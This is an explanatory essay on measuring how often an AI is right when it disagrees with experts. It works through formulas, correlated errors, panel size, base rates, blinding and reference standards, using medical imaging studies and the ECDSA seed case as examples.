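The same issue comes up when researchers plan studies comparing two medical tests. In *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, Stark, Hesse and colleagues (2022) give a range for how often two tests will disagree about patients who have the disease, from the difference between the tests' accuracies up to the rate expected if their errors are independent. In one example, CT detects 81% of pancreatic cancers and combined PET/CT detects 90%, and the planners assume that the two disagree on 9% of patients with cancer. That is the lowest possible rate, and it implies that PET/CT is right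 in every such disagreement. If the errors were independent, the tests would disagree on about 25% of these patients, and PET/CT would be right in 68% of the disagreements.

Shared errors have less effect on how often the AI is right in a disagreement when the two sides are about equally accurate. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals run an audit before adopting a language model, counting the cases that the clinician and the model both got right, only one got right, and both got wrong. In its hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model is wrong in 6%, and both are wrong in 1.5%, which is 2.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. These extra shared errors barely change how often the model is right when the two disagree (57%, compared with 56% if errors were independent), because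 the two accuracies differ by only two percentage points.

If a model and the clinicians are equally accurate, shared errors have no effect on *q*. Amoei and colleagues point out that of two models with 90% accuracy, one might make its errors on the same cases as clinicians while the other corrects the clinicians' mistakes. Suppose the clinicians are also 90% accurate. A model that shares nine tenths of their errors will disagree with them in 2% of cases, and one that shares none will disagree in 20%. Both models will be right in half of their disagreements with the clinicians, but the second could correct ten times as many of the clinicians' mistakes. A hospital choosing between them should look at the number of disagreements as well as *q*.

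A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that two judges share errors. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree in 90.5% of cases even if their errors are independent (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026). Shared errors would make them disagree less often than independent errors predict. The predicted rate of disagreement is *a* + *h* − 2*ah*, where *a* and *h* are the accuracies of the AI and the human.

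### Seven clinical data sets

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) provides the counts needed to apply the formula to real clinicians' judgments. In each of the paper's seven data sets, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table uses their first diagnoses. Three of the data sets come from one large endoscopy study, whose participants rated bleeding potential, inflammatory lesions and the activity of ulcerative colitis.

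| Data set | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | Disagreement rate | Disagreements in which the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80.2% | 76.3% | 32.8% | 284 of 507 (56%) |
| ECG | 70.0% | 59.3% | 30.5% | 173 of 256 (68%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 77.8% | 78.8% | 33.7% | 47 of 97 (48%) |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 83.5% | 73.0% | 29.3% | 1,025 of 1,510 (68%) |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 80.8% | 77.7% | 20.8% | 534 of 931 (57%) |
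| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80.0% | 82.6% | 26.6% | 519 of 1,154 (45%) |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 72.9% | 76.9% | 24.3% | 1,078 of 2,572 (42%) |

Applying the formula to the first three columns of percentages gives the same result as the counts in the last column. The two must match because the formula is algebra. For knee MRI, it gives 0.5 + 0.039/0.655, or 56%. An AI's own accuracy can be a poor guide to how often it is right in disagreements. Three of the AIs were right in 80% to 81% of all cases but in 56%, 57% and 45% of their disagreements. The ECG system had the lowest accuracy of the seven but one of the two best records in disagreements, because the clinicians reading the ECGs were right only 59% of the time.

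In colorectal endoscopy, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 cases, about twice the 663 expected if their errors were independent. Calculating from the two accuracies alone and assuming independence gives a disagreement rate of 38%, with the AI right in 45% of disagreements. The true figures were 24% and 42%. For the ECGs, where the AI was the more accurate side, the same method estimates that the AI was right in 62% of disagreements, while the true figure was 68%.

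These percentages should not be taken as typical of medical AI. Only the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones. The X-ray study had 12 images. Its counts add up to 288 judgments, although seven orthopaedists reading each image once would have made 84. Whatever the reason for the gap, its 97 disagreements are repeated judgments of a few patients, and a different dozen X-rays could easily have produced a different result. The clinicians also worked individually, and a panel might have been more accurate and been right in more of its disagreements with the AI.

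### Questions with more than two answers

When a question has three or more possible answers, the AI and the experts can disagree and both be wrong. If this happens in a share *r* of disagreements, the two sides' wins add up to (1 − *r*)*d* instead of *d*, and the formula becomes:

*q* = (1 − *r*)/2 + (*a* − *h*)/(2*d*)

In Adam and colleagues' test, the model and the human reviewers disagreed on 85 of 1,007 ratings. The subject expert sided with neither in 19 of those disagreements, so *r* is 0.22. The expert sided with the humans 14 more times than with the model, so the gap in accuracy over all 1,007 ratings is −1.4 percentage points. The formula gives 0.39 − 0.08, meaning the model was right in 31% of disagreements, the same as the direct count.

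The more accurate side is still right in more disagreements than its opponent, but it may not be right in most of them. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and the experts in 76%. They disagree in 30% of cases, and both are wrong in three tenths of those disagreements. The AI is then right in 42% of disagreements and the experts in 28%. The yes-or-no formula would give 57% for the AI.

*r* depends on how often the AI and the experts choose the same wrong answer, so you can't calculate it from their accuracies, even if you also know how often both are wrong on the same question. Suppose the same AI and experts answer multiple-choice questions with four options, and both are wrong on the same 10% of questions. If they always choose the same wrong option on those questions, the AI is right in 58% of disagreements. If each picks a wrong option at random, they match a third of the time, and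 the AI is right in 46% of disagreements.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) notes that researchers commonly assume that a human's and a model's errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. When there are more than two possible answers, researchers also need to know which wrong answer the human chose and how often the model matches it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In an extreme case, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. If AIs and experts also tend to choose the same wrong answers, *r* will be lower than random guessing would suggest, but this study compared models only with one another.

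Published counts often leave *r* uncertain. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of specially trained language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management pitches. Both were right on 24 pitches, only the AI on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. If the AI and the experts gave the same wrong answer on all 20 of those pitches, the AI was right in 32 of 45 disagreements, or 71%. If they never did, it was right in 32 of 65, or 49%. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by counting how often the two wrong answers matched.

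### When the formula misleads

The most common way to misuse the formula is to combine accuracies from different sets of cases. Suppose an AI company reports that its product is right 95% of the time, a separate study finds that experts are right 97% of the time, and the AI and experts disagree on 6% of the company's cases. Using these figures in the formula gives the result that the AI is right in a third of the disagreements. But if the company's cases were harder than the study's, and experts were right on only 93% of them, the AI was right in two thirds of the disagreements.

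*Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* (Leeflang and Reitsma, 2018) shows how often this problem arises with medical tests. Of 88 reviews of diagnostic accuracy in the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews, 52 set out to compare tests, but more than two thirds of the studies in those 52 had evaluated only one of the tests in question. Leeflang and Reitsma recommend comparing tests on the same patients and against the same reference standard where possible. They warn that even then, the patients may be unusual, because doctors may have ordered both tests only for people who were hard to diagnose.

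The disagreement rate can sometimes show that published accuracies don't apply to a particular set of cases. Two raters who are 95% and 97% accurate on the same yes-or-no questions must disagree on between 2% and 8% of them. If an AI and a group of experts with those published accuracies disagree on 12% of a hospital's scans, at least one of them must be less accurate on those scans than the published figure. A rate within the range doesn't prove that the published accuracies apply, as the previous example shows.

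The formula can also mislead when all three numbers come from the same cases but the result is applied to a different mix of cases. The effect can be large, as in Shi and colleagues' robot tasks. On the simpler instructions, the crowd workers correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused 2 that the workers accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right in 15 disagreements and the workers in 1. Overall, Sonnet was right in 17 of 66 disagreements, or 26%. But people presumably ask household robots to do safe tasks much more often than unsafe ones. If there were ten times as many safe tasks, and Sonnet and the workers behaved the same way on each kind, Sonnet would be right in 152 of 210 disagreements, or 72%.

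Even when the mix is right, an average can hide that the AI tends to be right in some groups of disagreements and the humans in others. Another of Shi and colleagues' tasks was to guess which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Sonnet was right in 100 of its 170 disagreements with the workers (59%). When the two replies were nearly identical, though, it was right in only 25 of 67 disagreements (37%), compared with 75 of 103 (73%) for the other pairs, so it would have been better to follow the workers on the nearly identical pairs.

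The contrast was even greater on questions about world cultures, where the task was to mark each of several proposed answers as true or false. Among cases where only one side was fully correct, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 (87%) when it had marked exactly one answer as true, but in only 23 of 119 (19%) when it had marked more than one. Most of these questions had exactly one true answer, so marking several was usually a mistake. Combining the two groups gives 57%, which is a bad estimate for either. There is no reason to rely on it, because we can see how many answers Sonnet marked before we know who was right. The formula also works within each group, but only with that group's accuracies and disagreement rate.

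## Defining the expert consensus and the contradiction

An AI that is right in 90% of cases can be right in 69% of its disagreements with one expert but only 24% of its disagreements with a panel of seven equally good experts. Before seeing the data, an investigator therefore has to decide whose answer represents "the experts" and how large a difference counts as a contradiction. They also have to decide how to account for the direction of each disagreement and whether either side knew the other's answer. An investigator who makes these decisions afterwards can choose the definitions that produce the figure they prefer.

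### One expert, a majority or a whole field

Suppose each expert gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and the experts' errors are independent. If seven of them vote, the majority is right whenever at least four are. The chance of exactly *k* correct votes is C(7, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(7−*k*), where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* experts from seven. For four, five, six and seven correct votes, this gives 11.5%, 27.5%, 36.7% and 21.0%, which add up to a 96.7% chance that the majority is right.

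If an AI is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the experts', then against one expert, only the AI is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and only the expert in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). The AI is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. Against the majority of seven, only the AI is right in 3.0% of cases and only the majority in 9.7%, so the AI is right in 24% of disagreements.

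| Independent experts voting | Accuracy of the majority | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 69% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 51% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 36% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 24% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 15% |

The middle column illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. But the members' average accuracy alone doesn't determine the result. *More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, considers three jurors who are right 70% of the time on average. Their majority is right in 78% of cases if each juror is right 70% of the time, but in every case if two are always right and the third is right 10% of the time.

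How often the AI is right also depends on the size of the majority against it. When equally good, independent experts vote on opposite sides, their votes cancel, so a 4–3 majority against the AI carries as much weight as one expert. The AI is right in 69% of those disagreements, but in 12% when the vote is 5–2, 0.9% when it is 6–1 and about 0.05% when all seven contradict it. Requiring at least five of the seven experts to agree excludes the 4–3 splits and lowers the share of disagreements in which the AI is right from 24% to 5%.

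Many clinics use two readers and call in a third only when the two disagree. With independent experts, this gives the same answers as a majority of three. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the third reader's verdict is just one more opinion, since a different third reader might have decided the other way. It analyses German screening data in which two doctors independently read about 201,000 mammograms and disagreed on 15,834 (8%). Whatever the AI reported in those cases, it contradicted one of the two doctors, so whether it contradicted "the experts" depended on the third reader.

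Credentials are an imperfect guide to which expert answer is most accurate. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) pooled doctors' independent diagnoses of online cases in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*. Groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists, even on cases in the specialists' own field. An AI that contradicts such a group may therefore be more likely to be wrong than one that contradicts a single specialist.

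This arithmetic assumes that experts' errors are independent, which isn't true in any real field. It implies that the majority view of a field with thousands of members is practically infallible, and that an AI that contradicts it is almost always wrong.

### Why experts make the same mistakes

When one expert misjudges a case, others are likely to make the same mistake, because they see the same blurred image or incomplete history and many of them learned from the same textbooks.

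Suppose each expert is right on 85% of ordinary cases, which make up 90% of the total, and on only 35% of the other 10%, which are misleading. Each expert is still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of seven is now right on 98.8% of the ordinary cases but only 20% of the misleading ones, so its overall accuracy is 90.9%, compared with 96.7% for independent experts. An AI that is right on 90% of each kind of case is right in 47% of its disagreements with this majority, about twice the figure for independent experts. It is still right in 69% of its disagreements with a single expert.

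Adding more experts hardly helps. A very large panel would get every ordinary case right and every misleading case wrong, so its accuracy would settle at 90% and the AI would be right in half of their disagreements. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a panel grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. When an AI contradicts a whole field, the number of experts who disagree with it therefore matters much less than how often the field as a whole is misled, which can't be determined by counting votes.

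Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*), where *n* is the number of voters and *φ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. In the example *φ* is 0.14, so the seven experts count as about 3.8 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models judging how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their *φ* was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. On that task and two similar ones, samples of ten human answers counted as between 4.0 and 5.8. The humans were ordinary annotators, so the figures for trained specialists could be quite different.

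*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. The average radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women who had cancer and 33.6% of those who didn't. If radiologists' errors were independent, a majority vote of five average radiologists would recall 90.9% of the women with cancer and 21.4% of those without. When the study varied the number of votes needed for a recall, groups of five could raise detection to 86.1% with about as many false alarms as a single reader, or cut false alarms to 22.6% with about the same detection. They could not match both of the rates expected from independent errors at once.

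Real panels are still worth convening. In the mammogram data, groups voting by majority beat even their best member, and performance kept improving up to about nine readers. An AI's record against a real panel will usually fall between its record against one expert and its record against an ideal panel of the same size.

Shared errors also make unanimity more common and less informative. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. At least two advisers take each side on about 95% of questions when errors are independent, but on 63% when errors are strongly correlated. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

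### Five, six and seven radiologists against an AI

The brittle-bone study by Pauling and colleagues makes it possible to check how much the size of a majority matters in practice. Five consultants and two trainees separately drew boxes around suspected fractures on 336 images from 48 children, without seeing the AI's results. The 86 cases in which at least five of the seven contradicted the AI can be split by how many radiologists were on the other side:

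| Radiologists contradicting the AI | AI right when it alone reported a fracture | AI right when only the radiologists did | AI right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 3 of 12 | 2 of 18 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Six | 0 of 5 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Seven | 0 of 10 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Total | 3 of 27 | 7 of 59 | 10 of 86 (12%) |

The AI never beat a unanimous panel in 26 cases. With so few cases, its long-run share of wins against unanimous panels could still be as high as about 13%, but the lack of wins is probably not just luck. If the AI's ten wins had been spread at random among all 86 cases, there would have been only about a 2% chance that none were against a unanimous panel.

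The result against six radiologists is more surprising. In this study, the AI was right on about 65% of individual findings and the average radiologist on about 76%. If all their errors had been independent, the AI would have been right in roughly 5% of its disagreements with five radiologists and 0.5% of those with six. It was actually right in 17% of each. This rough calculation suggests that the radiologists made many of the same errors.

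Another possible explanation for some of these cases is that the radiologists didn't agree on where the fracture was. All five of the AI's wins against six radiologists were cases where the radiologists reported a fracture that wasn't there, and Pauling and colleagues didn't require these false alarms to be in the same place. Six radiologists who each marked a different spot would still count as six against the AI.

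The 86 cases also exclude every 4–3 split. The AI may well have done better in those, so the 12% figure applies to its disagreements with large majorities and may not hold for its disagreements with radiologists in general.

### Which side reports the condition

The direction of disagreement can matter more than the size of the panel. Working out its effect requires a judge's sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition in which the judge reports it, and specificity, the share of cases without the condition in which the judge doesn't report it.

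Suppose 400,000 women attend breast screening and 0.5% of them, or 2,000, have cancer. The AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while the experts have 85% and 97%. Their errors are independent both among the women with cancer and among those without. Multiplying the rates gives the number of disagreements in each direction:

| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | AI right |
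|---|---|---|---|
| AI yes, experts no | 2,000 × 0.90 × 0.15 = 270 | 398,000 × 0.05 × 0.97 = 19,303 | 270 of 19,573 (1.4%) |
| AI no, experts yes | 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 170 | 398,000 × 0.95 × 0.03 = 11,343 | 11,343 of 11,513 (98.5%) |

Over both directions together the AI is right in 37% of disagreements, a figure that is badly wrong for either one. The contrast has little to do with the AI's skill. Hardly anyone in this population has cancer, so whichever side reports no cancer is nearly always right. The same accuracies give very different results at other base rates:

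| Base rate | AI right when only it reports cancer | AI right when only the experts do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 24% | 75% |
| 50% | 74% | 25% |

A base rate of 0.5% is realistic for screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women without AI support and 6.7 with it.

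The AI's lone warnings have some value even though each has only a 1.4% chance of being right. That is nearly three times the base rate, and a clinic that dismissed all of these warnings would miss 270 cancers.

A Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women produced figures close to the calculated ones. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, describes how two radiologists and an AI independently read each mammogram, and a consensus discussion then decided which flagged women to recall. The AI alone flagged 1,886 examinations, and doctors found cancer in 19 of those women (1.0%). Both radiologists but not the AI flagged 629, and doctors found 9 cancers, so the AI was right in at most 98.6% of those cases. Only recalled women had further tests, and the discussion recalled 86 of the 1,886, so the true share with cancer among women flagged only by the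 AI could be higher than 1.0%.

The trial also shows that the definition of the experts' answer affects how often the AI is right when it reports cancer and the experts don't. The AI and exactly one radiologist flagged another 632 examinations, which led to 61 cancer diagnoses. If one radiologist's flag counts as a "yes" from the experts, these are agreements. If both radiologists have to flag the examination, these become disagreements in which only the AI reported cancer, and the share of correct warnings among such disagreements rises from 1.0% to 3.2% (80 of 2,518).

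Sensitivities and specificities measured in a study with many cancers may not hold at a lower base rate, because experts behave differently when they see more disease. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares two sets of readings of the same 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists in ordinary screening had flagged 34% of the examinations, with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 96%. Radiologists who read them in a study where half the cases were cancers flagged 59%, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 67%. The two groups were made up of different radiologists, which may explain some of the difference.

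The choice of radiologists could greatly change how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them. The AI in that study had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. If its errors were independent of the radiologists' errors, it would be right in 18% of the cases it cleared when the screening radiologists reported cancer, but in 55% when the study radiologists did. Both calculations use the same AI and the same cases.

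### How large a difference counts

A definition of disagreement can be so loose that it misses important conflicts, or so strict that it buries them among trivial ones. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* used a strict rule that required a match on the number, size and location of nodules. Under that rule, 84% of scans were discrepant, or 52% counting only nodules that required action. Counting only disputes over whether such a nodule had been detected leaves 28%. The other disputes about these nodules were over their size, their density or which lobe they were in.

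On one scan, the AI and the radiologist found the same nodule, but the AI measured it as 8 mm and the radiologist as 5 mm. The strict rule counts this as a disagreement, so an AI could find every nodule and still be wrong in most of its disagreements because it tends to overestimate nodule size. That error rate would be useful if doctors use size to decide on a follow-up scan, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to believe the AI when it reports a nodule that the radiologist missed.

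The unit of counting has a similar effect. Pauling and colleagues scored the same readings in several ways. When they scored individual fractures, a box had to overlap the true location by at least 40% to count as correct, and the AI was 11 percentage points less accurate than the average radiologist. When they scored whole images, any mark on an image that contained a fracture counted as correct, and the gap was between two and three points. If the AI marks the wrong part of a broken bone and a radiologist marks the right part, they disagree about the fracture but agree about the image. A surgeon needs the count by fracture, but someone deciding which children should see a specialist may only need the count by image.

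When experts answer in their own words, researchers also have to decide which answers mean the same thing. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors with language models on 2,133 written cases. They converted each free-text diagnosis to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would match.

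The doctors and models could each list several diagnoses in order of likelihood, so the definition of a contradiction also depends on whether we compare their first diagnoses or their whole lists. If a doctor puts the correct diagnosis first and the model puts it third, they disagree about the most likely diagnosis, but both have the right answer on their lists. Depending on the model, a doctor and a model ranked the correct diagnosis differently, or only one of them listed it, in 46% to 51% of cases.

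In 34% of the cases, the person who wrote the case had accepted more than one diagnosis as correct, so a doctor and an AI could give different answers and both be right. Investigators should count such cases separately, because scoring only one answer as correct would make the other look wrong.

### Recording answers before either side sees the other's

Disagreement-conditional accuracy is meant to compare two judgments, so the AI and the experts each have to reach their own before seeing the other's. Otherwise, some disagreements disappear before anyone can count them, and the missing ones are not a random sample.

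Pauling and colleagues had radiologists read every image twice, first without the AI's marks and then, after an eight-week break, with them. In the first round, the AI was right on 276 of the 336 images and the average radiologist on about 284. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 44% to 46% of their disagreements, depending on how many images both got wrong. In the second round, the average radiologist switched to the AI's answer on about 37 images, of which the AI was right on 31, and switched away from it on about 13. After these changes, the AI was right in 15% to 32% of the remaining disagreements.

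The images and the AI were the same for both sets of readings. The radiologists had mostly accepted the AI's advice when it was good, which removed many of the disagreements in which it was right. An investigator with only the second set of readings would have greatly underestimated how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the radiologists. Practice may explain some of the radiologists' improvement, but three quarters of their changes were in the AI's direction.

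The bias can also go in the opposite direction, when experts give in to bad advice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Each time a reader dropped a correct finding, a disagreement in which the reader was right became an error that the reader and the AI shared.

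Experience only partly protects experts from being swayed by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

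However, experts sometimes move away from the AI's answer. In the British study, readers' specificity on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39% after they saw the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did when the AI displayed three warnings. Because seeing the AI's answer can push experts in either direction, no standard correction can recover the judgments they would have made without it.

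Showing experts the AI's output can also weaken their consensus. After the radiologists in Pauling and colleagues' study saw the AI's marks, their agreement score for whole images rose from 0.57 to 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority formed this way partly reflects the AI's influence. Discussion among the experts can have a similar effect, and Wolf and colleagues prefer counting independent votes partly because it avoids groupthink.

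The AI should likewise answer without seeing the experts' answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a GPT-4 system that was supposed to analyse each case independently before comparing its conclusions with a doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first, but 48% of the time when the doctor's answers were already in the conversation. Instructions to ignore those answers didn't reliably prevent this. To measure how often such a system contradicts doctors, an investigator should give it each case in a fresh session, without the doctor's opinion, and save its answer before comparing the two.

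## Finding out who was right

Once both sides' answers are on record, an investigator needs a reference standard that depends on neither of them. Many evaluations instead treat the experts' consensus as the correct answer. Every disagreement then counts as a mistake by the AI, so the AI's disagreement-conditional accuracy is zero however good it is. The yes-or-no formula gives the same result. If the experts' accuracy is 100% by definition, the AI's accuracy is 1 − *d*, and *q* = 1/2 − *d*/(2*d*) = 0.

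### When the experts' answers are the answer key

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran an AI on emergency chest X-rays at a Taiwanese hospital for three months without showing doctors the results. Among 20,908 cases, the AI reported a rib fracture in 1,357 where the radiologist did not, and the radiologist reported one in 148 where the AI did not. The study used the radiologist's final report as its reference standard, so all 1,505 disagreements counted as AI errors.

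The researchers then looked at 11 of the 1,357 patients who also had a CT scan during the same visit. CT confirmed a fracture in seven of them. In the other four, the AI had mistaken the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a marker on a chest tube and image noise for fractures. The AI was therefore right in at least seven disagreements that the study had scored as errors.

Nobody knows how many more fractures the radiologists missed. The researchers chose the 11 cases because a CT scan existed and the case was clinically relevant, so they are not a random sample. If the AI had been right in 7 of every 11 of the 1,357 cases, the radiologists would have missed about 860 fractures and reported about 580. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that up to half of rib fractures may go unnoticed on X-rays in busy departments. Even at that rate, the radiologists would have missed only about 580, and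 the AI would have been right in at most 43% of the cases.

All 11 checks also involved cases where only the AI reported a fracture. Correcting the answer key in those cases alone can raise the AI's score but never lower it. A fair review would also need CT scans for some of the 148 patients where only the radiologist reported a fracture. Huang and colleagues kept the radiologists' reports as their official standard, partly because changing it after the study could introduce bias.

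The same design is common outside medicine. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that AI judges calibrated to experts' views of political content matched the expert consensus about as well as the experts matched one another. That is good evidence that the AI can stand in for the experts, but it can't show whether the AI was right when it disagreed with their consensus.

An answer key written by an AI creates the opposite problem. In a code-quality benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), senior engineers scored 15 of 54 directories of code, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. An engineer who disagrees with that model about one of the 39 is counted as wrong by definition. The paper acknowledges that it argues against this arrangement, and explains that the alternative was no benchmark.

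A reference standard can also be right in nearly all cases and still be useless for judging disagreements. In the 1,000-case example, the AI was right in 20 of its 60 disagreements with the panel. If the reference standard is wrong in 20 of the 1,000 cases, the result depends on which 20. If they are the cases in which only the AI was right, the AI will appear to be right in none of the disagreements. If they are all among the 40 cases in which only the panel was right, the AI will appear to be right in 40 of the 60. A standard that is 98% accurate can therefore produce any result from 0% to 67%. Investigators need to know how often the standard is wrong in disagreements, and whether those errors favor the AI or the panel.

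### Later outcomes

Sometimes an investigator can wait for an outcome that neither the AI nor the experts decide, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a patient falls ill.

How often the AI turns out to be right depends on how long investigators wait for a diagnosis. Suppose the AI flagged the mammograms of 1,000 women whom radiologists had cleared. If doctors diagnose cancer in 5 of them within one year, 12 within two years and 20 within five, the AI was right in 0.5%, 1.2% or 2% of these disagreements. Investigators who stop early count slow-growing cancers as false alarms, while those who wait longer credit the AI with detecting tumours that didn't exist at the time of the scan.

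To tell how much of the five-year figure is due to the AI, the investigator also needs the cancer rate among women whom both the AI and the experts cleared. If 15 in 1,000 of those women were diagnosed within five years, most of the 20 diagnoses could have occurred even if the AI had detected nothing. The investigator should choose a follow-up period that suits the decision the figure will inform, and do so before seeing the results. Long follow-up also has a practical drawback, because the hospital may be using a different version of the AI by the time five-year outcomes are available.

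When an AI and experts disagree about a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of whose probabilities are better, so judging between them takes many such disagreements. For example, an AI might give an event a 70% chance when experts give it 40%. If the event happens, the AI gave that outcome 1.75 times the probability the experts did (0.7/0.4). If it doesn't, the experts gave that outcome twice the probability the AI did (0.6/0.3).

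A prediction can also change the outcome. If a doctor acts on an AI's warning and prevents a heart attack, the AI will look wrong. And some decisions leave no outcome to observe, as when a lender refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Better instruments

A more accurate test, such as CT for a suspected fracture on an X-ray, avoids the wait and shows the patient's condition at about the time of the original reading. But CT scans expose patients to more radiation and cost more, so hospitals can't give one to everybody. Someone also has to interpret the CT scan, and that person shouldn't know whether the AI or the human expert reported a fracture on the X-ray.

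A CT scan can establish whether a rib was broken, but not whether a careful radiologist could have seen the break on the X-ray. Someone deciding whether to believe the AI only needs to know whether the rib was broken. A hospital investigating whether a radiologist was careless also needs to know whether the break could be seen on the X-ray. If it relies on the CT alone, it could mistake an excusable miss for negligence.

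### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers can be checked by rerunning a computation or verifying a proof, without trusting whoever proposed them. In October 2026, an AI produced such an answer about the origins of ECDSA, a widely used digital signature standard.

ECDSA relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST published a set of them in 2000, each derived from a number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. According to *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026), Solinas said in emails that the seeds came from hashing (scrambling by a fixed rule) a humorous English message. He no longer remembered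 the message but thought it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for anyone who could find out how the seeds were made.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives a different explanation: "It's just timestamps". The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the theory about a message, so the prompt didn't steer the model toward or away from the accepted story.

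Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked this by writing his own version of the procedure. It starts the generator with a time, takes 20 bytes of output as a possible seed, tests whether that seed gives a valid curve, and moves on to the next 20 bytes. Starting from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for P-256, one of the NIST curves. Coincidence can't explain the match, because someone who tried every second of 1997 and 1998, and the first 6,000 candidates after each, would have less than one chance in 10^36 of finding a particular 20-byte number by luck.

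The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda couldn't find out why the rest were left out. But the result does rule out a method of sabotage that two cryptographers had described. That method needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, and Valsorda calculates that even on generous assumptions, the clock left the NSA with barely 30, or about a trillion times fewer choices.

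This case is weak evidence of how often AI is right when it contradicts experts. Claude contradicted one insider's memory of events from the 1990s, which Valsorda calls "lore", not a conclusion that cryptographers had tested. The case also became known because Claude's answer was right. To include it in a rate, we would need to know how many similar puzzles the model had got wrong.

The check was also more informative because Claude was right. If its procedure had failed to reproduce the seeds, the failure would have shown that Claude was wrong, but not that Solinas was right. Similarly, a valid proof settles a mathematical disagreement, but a flawed one doesn't, because the claim might still be true. Anyone who counts only the disagreements that ended in a successful check will therefore tend to overestimate how often the AI was right.

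### Planted answers and old questions

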